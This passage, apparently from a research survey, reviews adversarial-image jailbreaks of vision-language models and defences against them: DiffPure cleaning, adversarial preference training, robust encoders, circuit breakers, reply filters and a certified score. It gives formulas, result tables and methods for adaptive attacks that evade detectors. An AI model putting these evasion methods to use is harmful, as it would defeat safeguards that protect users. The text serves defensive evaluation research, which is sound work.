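Each estimate takes two evaluations of the loss, however many pixels the image has. Testing the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image one by one would take at least that many evaluations. However, each estimate is very noisy, because the formula assigns every pixel the combined effect of all of them. The attacker therefore needs many estimates before the errors average out.

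Guan and colleagues describe the method as needing only the model's inputs and outputs, but the outputs must include enough information to compute the loss. For a target text, that means the probability the model gives each token. A service that returns only finished text doesn't provide these probabilities, and it may also detect or limit thousands of nearly identical queries.

Besides their 83% on InstructBLIP, Guan and colleagues report transfer rates of up to 64.2% for images made on MiniGPT-4. The method shows that gradients aren't strictly necessary, but its success on InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023, is weak evidence that it would work on a well-defended commercial service.

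None of the studies cited here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. The newest commercial models tested were GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhang and colleagues targeted in September and October 2026. They also used GPT-6, but only to judge the replies.

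## Defences and how they were tested

A jailbreak image works only if it survives any processing before it reaches the vision encoder, the model gives a harmful answer, and that answer passes any output filter. Developers can intervene at each of these points. Many defences have greatly reduced the success rate of some attack, but researchers usually tested them on images optimised without taking the defence into account. Adaptive attacks, which include the defence in the optimisation, are a much harder test.

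### Cleaning the image

Qi and colleagues tried to destroy the attacker's pixel pattern with DiffPure, a method that adds noise to an image and then has a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, restore it. The noisy version is

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where x is the image, η is random noise and α sets how much of the image survives. At a noise level √(1 − α) of 0.25, the original keeps a weight of 0.97, and at 0.75 it keeps 0.66. The diffusion model then fills in what a natural picture would contain, ideally without the pattern.

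The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 wrote text with at least one toxic trait when given prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and images optimised for the 66 derogatory sentences. With an ordinary image, the rate was 34.8%.

| Optimised image | Not cleaned | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
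| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At ε = 64/255 and with no limit, cleaning with DiffPure brought toxicity close to the ordinary rate at every noise level. Oddly, it worked least well on the faintest pattern, ε = 16/255, where two of the three noise levels removed less than a third of the extra toxicity. The rates varied by only about a percentage point between repeated tests, so chance variation in the replies probably doesn't explain this. But each row of results appears to rest on a single image, and DiffPure is random, so cleaning the same image again might have given a different result. The comparison also lacks a cleaned version of the ordinary image, which would show whether cleaning lowers toxicity by itself.

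Qi and colleagues did not optimise new images against DiffPure, and they warn that an adaptive attack might weaken it. They did not measure how DiffPure affects ordinary use. Since its diffusion model redraws the whole picture, it could plausibly alter small print and other fine detail.

Bailey and colleagues tested two defences that need less computation: adding random noise to the pixels and compressing the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. They tested these on images that force LLaVA to write a fixed sentence. Jailbreak images have a looser target, so they might still work after more damage.

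Images with a larger perturbation budget withstood more noise. The patches trained to work anywhere in a picture were the most robust. They kept working under heavy noise and compression, even though Bailey and colleagues had not optimised them for either. These patches contained recognisable text and objects, which people can also still see through noise.

To train those patches, Bailey and colleagues moved the patch to a random position at each step, so the optimisation favoured patterns that worked on average. An adaptive attack on a random cleaning method follows the same principle and minimises

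average over T of L(T(X))

where T is one random run of the cleaning method. This is harder with DiffPure than with simple noise, because the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model. But a gradient that is hard to compute doesn't make a model robust. Bailey and colleagues cite work from 2018 on "obfuscated gradients", a common flaw in which a defence blocks the usual attack but remains open to a better one.

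### Training on the worst image

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. For each harmful request, the developer looks for the image change that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L_θ(X + δ, request, refusal) ]

Here θ is the weights, no value in δ may exceed ε, and L is the loss on the refusal, which is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. Once the weights change, those images may stop working, so the developer has to run the attack again. With ten attack steps per update, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

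Qi and colleagues thought adversarial training would take too much computation for models of this size. They also noted that it assumes only small changes to the image, a limit that someone jailbreaking their own model has no reason to follow. Progress on image classifiers has also been slow. According to Bailey and colleagues, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, rose only from 65.9% to 70.7% between October 2020 and August 2023.

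Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, made the cost manageable by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models on 200 harmful examples and 500 ordinary ones. They first trained a model to refuse under attack. They then used it as the fixed reference for direct preference optimisation, with the loss

L = − log σ( β log [p_θ(safe | X + δ) / p_ref(safe | X)] − β log [p_θ(harmful | X + δ) / p_ref(harmful | X)] )

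where "safe" and "harmful" are the two replies in a training pair, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the reference. The attack picks δ to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. To lower the loss, the model has to favour the safe reply more strongly than the reference does, even with the altered image in front of it.

The table shows attack success rates for the optimised images, tested on 200 harmful requests, and for jailbreak text written into pictures, tested on a separate benchmark. The last column is the score on LLaVABench, a test of ordinary visual conversation.

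| Model and training | One image for all requests | One image per request | Jailbreak text in a picture | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.5% | 84.0% | 22.2% | 59.5 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 19.0% | 76.0% | 0.5% | 53.6 |
| + ordinary preference training | 12.0% | 33.0% | 0.7% | 54.4 |
| + adversary-aware training | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.5% | 48.5% | 8.5% | 66.8 |
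| + supervised fine-tuning | 6.5% | 22.5% | 2.0% | 58.6 |
| + ordinary preference training | 2.0% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 59.1 |
| + adversary-aware training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.9 |

On LLaVA-1.5, supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated the weakness to legible text but did little against images optimised for a single request. Adversarial training stopped nearly all of those images too. This result is the best evidence so far for the broad version of the coverage explanation, that a model fails on optimised images because its safety training never included any.

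The defence caused a large drop in performance, although Weng and colleagues call it slight. LLaVABench scores fell by 19% for one model and 24% for the other. That benchmark has only 60 questions, but LLaVA-1.6's score also fell by 13% on a test of reading text in images. Scores on a multiple-choice test hardly changed.

Weng and colleagues also used a limited set of attacks, making the training images with projected gradient descent and testing with two existing optimised attacks. A success rate near zero could mean that few jailbreak images remain, or that the usual search no longer finds them. Longer searches and different targets would help show which is true.

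### Replacing the vision encoder

Another approach leaves the backbone alone and makes the encoder less sensitive. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA, with the loss

L(g, X) = max over δ of ‖g(X + δ) − g₀(X)‖²

where g₀ is the original encoder and g the new one. The new encoder learns to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors that the old one gave the unaltered picture. The connector and backbone still receive familiar vectors, so they need no retraining. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

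For a connector that is a single matrix W, as in the first LLaVA, the benefit follows from one line of algebra:

‖W · g(X + δ) − W · g₀(X)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖g(X + δ) − g₀(X)‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. If the encoder's output barely moves, neither does the backbone's input. But the training covers only changes within ε, which was at most 4/255 here. An attacker who starts from noise has no original photograph to stay close to. And even a perfect encoder would only return the model to its behaviour with an ordinary picture, which in LLaVA's case already weakened refusals.

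Schlarmann and colleagues mainly tested attacks that worsen a model's captions and answers. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where higher scores are better.

| Encoder | Captions | Captions, attacked at 4/255 | Reading text in images | Reading text, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
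| Fine-tuned at ε = 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

The new encoders helped a lot, but the model still lost more than half of its caption score under attack. Without an attack, the more robust encoder lowered the caption score by 11% and the score for reading text by 26%. Schlarmann and colleagues also report resistance to jailbreak attacks, but note that earlier jailbreak work allowed attackers much larger changes than they did.

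Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested robust encoders on jailbreak images. Their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, learns to give the altered and unaltered versions of a picture vectors that point in the same direction. They compared it with Robust CLIP and with JailGuard, which makes several altered copies of an input and checks whether the model answers them inconsistently. The jailbreak images followed Niu and colleagues' method, with an agreeing reply as the target and a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255.

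| Defence | LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B | LLaVA with Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| JailGuard | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Robust CLIP, ε = 4/255 | 18.3% | 24.0% |
| Sim-CLIP+, ε = 4/255 | 15.0% | 19.3% |

This was an easy test, because Hossain and Imteaj optimised the images on MiniGPT-4 and then transferred them to LLaVA, which has a different encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that images rarely transfer between models, so the optimisation may have contributed little even to the undefended rates. Hossain and Imteaj don't give success rates for an ordinary image, which would show how much it contributed. They also used only 25 requests, so the standard error on a rate of 28% is about 9 points, and the 13-point gain from Sim-CLIP+ on the LLaMA-2 model could be due to chance.

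Hossain and Imteaj also tested the LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA with images made using Qi and colleagues' method. At ε = 128/255, Sim-CLIP+ lowered the share of outputs with at least one of six toxic traits from 62% to 34%. Some figures in the same results can't be right. For the undefended model at ε = 16/255, 43% of outputs had at least one of the six traits, yet 48% had "toxicity", which is one of them.

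Sim-CLIP+ had little effect on ordinary use. Caption scores changed by about 3% at most, and accuracy on questions about images rose slightly. Hossain and Imteaj count it as a strength that the method is "effectively obfuscating gradients", but this same flaw misled earlier researchers about their defences. They report no attack optimised through the new encoder.

A robust encoder also gives less protection when the harm is visible in the picture, because the encoder is supposed to preserve what the picture shows. On Hades, which combines legible harmful text with harmful images, attacks on models with Sim-CLIP+ still succeeded 64% to 74% of the time.

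### Breaking off the answer

Circuit breakers are meant to stop a harmful answer even after the model has agreed to give one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its internal state while writing harmful text no longer resembles the state that the original model would have had. If r₀ is the original state and r the new one, the two losses are

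harmful text: max(0, cos(r₀, r))  and  ordinary text: ‖r₀ − r‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the state for harmful text until it is perpendicular to its original direction, and leaves the state for ordinary text unchanged. If the model starts a harmful answer, it lacks the state it needs to continue, so it refuses or produces nonsense.

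Refusal training mostly lowers the probability that the model starts by agreeing, while circuit breakers lower the probability that it goes on to give a real answer. With circuit breakers, an image can therefore make the model output the target phrase, "Sure, here is", without the attacker getting a real answer.

Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT with a Mistral backbone. They optimised images for 1,000 steps at ε = 32/255, using an agreeing reply as the target, and judged the replies to 133 harmful requests by hand. Circuit breakers cut compliance by 84% relative to the original model and changed scores on two general benchmarks by no more than 0.5%. A written instruction to avoid harmful replies gave no visible protection against the same attack.

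That is a much better trade-off between safety and usefulness than adversarial training achieved, but the attack was poorly matched to the defence. It optimised only the opening of the answer, while the circuit breakers act mainly on what follows, so the search did not favour images that keep the rest of the answer intact. The low compliance rate shows that a standard jailbreak image fails, but not that every image would.

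Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested the text-only versions in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and their results give reason for doubt. They attacked the models by optimising input vectors directly, as Zou and colleagues had also done.

| Test | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Re-test, before sampling extra replies | 57.2% | 51.7% |
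| Re-test, up to 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The figure in the last row partly reflects the extra tries, but the one in the middle row is already several times higher than in the original evaluation. The re-test doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other training, because the same attack also reached 100% on three models without them. It also leaves open how well circuit breakers resist image attacks, because Schwinn and Geisler did not test the vision-language model, and an attacker who can choose any input vectors has more freedom than one who has to produce them through a picture and an encoder. But the circuit-breaker team had greatly overestimated robustness in a closely related test, so its image result needs an independent check.

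### Filters on the input and the reply

A filter that looks for harmful pictures is poorly suited to detecting jailbreak images, because an optimised image can still show something harmless, such as a panda. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that Llama Guard Vision, a model that screens images, did not flag its optimised images.

A filter that reads the reply has a better chance. The attacker needs the model to write something harmful and the filter to miss it:

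p(harm reaches the user) = p(harmful reply) × p(filter misses it | harmful reply)

An image optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing raises the chance that the model complies, but not the chance that the filter misses a harmful reply. If the filter is a separate model that receives only text, the image can affect it only through the words of the reply, which contain the harmful content whether or not they begin with "Sure". To use invented numbers, if the image makes the model comply 92% of the time and the filter misses 10% of harmful replies, the attack would succeed about 9% of the time.

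Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If the filter had an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful reply, at least one of 20 would get through 88% of the time. Misses probably cluster on certain requests and styles of answer, so the real figure would differ. An attacker who knows the filter could also optimise for replies it tends to miss.

Zou and colleagues tested a related method on text models. They trained a small neural network to recognise harmful content in the model's internal state, ran it on every token of the reply, and replaced the reply with a refusal if the network flagged any token. The success rate of the GCG attack fell from 88.7% to 14.6% on Mistral and from 44.5% to 9.1% on Llama 3. The refusal rate in ordinary conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.6% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

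Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. This matters more for a detector that checks internal states than for one that checks finished text. An image affects the internal state directly, so an attacker with the weights could search for pixels that produce both a harmful answer and a harmless-looking state.

Qi and colleagues add that filters and image cleaning protect only a service that the developer runs, because someone with a copy of an open model can run it without them. This is less of a problem for the companies behind the leading commercial models. But the tests of filters and detectors described here used open models, so they are weak evidence of how well a commercial service would handle optimised images.

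### A score that needs no attack

Running attacks takes time, and a failed attack proves little. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, proposed to measure robustness from a model's ordinary behaviour instead. They use a diffusion model to generate many variants of a picture, pair each with a set of prompts and have a toxicity classifier judge the replies. The score is

R = √(π/2) × average of max(0, p(non-toxic) − p(toxic))

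The theorem states that, with enough samples, no change to the image with an ℓ₂ length below R can make the reply toxic. R ranges from 0 to about 1.25. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths a function, which limits how fast its value can change. If the model starts with a wide safety margin, a small change to the image therefore can't eliminate it.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The smoothing argument applies when the noise is added to the same thing that the attacker changes. Here the Gaussian noise goes into the image generator, while the attacker alters the picture that comes out. Applying the argument therefore requires the generated pictures to vary like Gaussian noise, and there is no reason to expect pictures of faces to do so.

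Another problem is that an average over prompts can't guarantee safety for each one. If one prompt has a margin of 1.00 and another has a margin of 0.02, the combined score is 0.64, but the second prompt by itself would justify a limit of only 0.025.

Even if the theorem held, it would cover only tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the maximum score of 1.25 corresponds to a change of less than one brightness step per value, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. Changing every value by 16 steps gives a distance of about 24. Carlini and colleagues' attacks on MiniGPT-4 needed an average distance of about 2.5, so even the maximum score would not have ruled them out.

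The score could still be a useful indicator, though not a guarantee. Li and colleagues compared it with the success of Qi and colleagues' attack at ε = 16/255.

| Model | Retention Score for images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% |

The two rankings agree, but two random rankings of three models would agree one time in six. Within LLaVA, the score only partly tracks attack success. Pictures of men had the lowest score of the four groups tested, which should mean the highest risk, but they had the lowest attack success rate. The score's main advantage is speed. Computing it took between 33 and 106 minutes per model, compared with 493 to 1,005 minutes for the attacks.

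The score can also be calculated for services that keep their weights private. GPT-4V scored 1.21, close to the maximum. Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.25 with its content blocking off and between 1.19 and 1.25 with it on. Li and colleagues counted every blocked request as completely non-toxic, so the score measures the filter together with the model. They did not test image attacks on either service. A high score shows that the service rarely wrote toxic text when given ordinary faces, but Bailey and colleagues' results on LLaVA showed that a model's good behaviour on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how it behaves under attack.

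### What a convincing test needs

None of these jailbreak evaluations is complete, but together they show what a good one would contain. The attacker should have the defended model's weights, know how the defence works, and optimise through every part of it, averaging over any random steps. The optimisation target should also suit the defence. An agreeing opening is a fair target against a model that relies on refusing at the start, but a model with circuit breakers or a reply filter should be tested with a target that rewards a complete answer.

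If that attack fails, the researchers need evidence that it was strong enough to succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues' approach of planting a solution and checking that the attack finds it would help. Schwinn and Geisler also suggest removing the limits on the attacker. An attack that can change a continuous input without limit should succeed nearly every time, so a low success rate usually means the attack is weak. This check needs care with jailbreak images, because Bailey and colleagues' attack did worse without a limit. Researchers should therefore look at the loss and read the replies as well as count successes.

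Tests of a defence need an ordinary image as a control, both with and without the defence. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the defence stopped the optimised pattern or just made the model refuse more often. Tests also need enough requests, because an attack that fails on all 25 requests in a test could still have a true success rate as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. If real users can try again, the test should allow several attempts per request and check that the judge isn't marking failed attempts as successes.

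Finally, the researchers should measure how well the model performs in ordinary use, with exactly the settings that produced the safety result. The tests should include harmless questions that sound dangerous and tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading small text. Adversarial training and robust encoders both made models worse at reading text, a loss that a multiple-choice test could easily miss.
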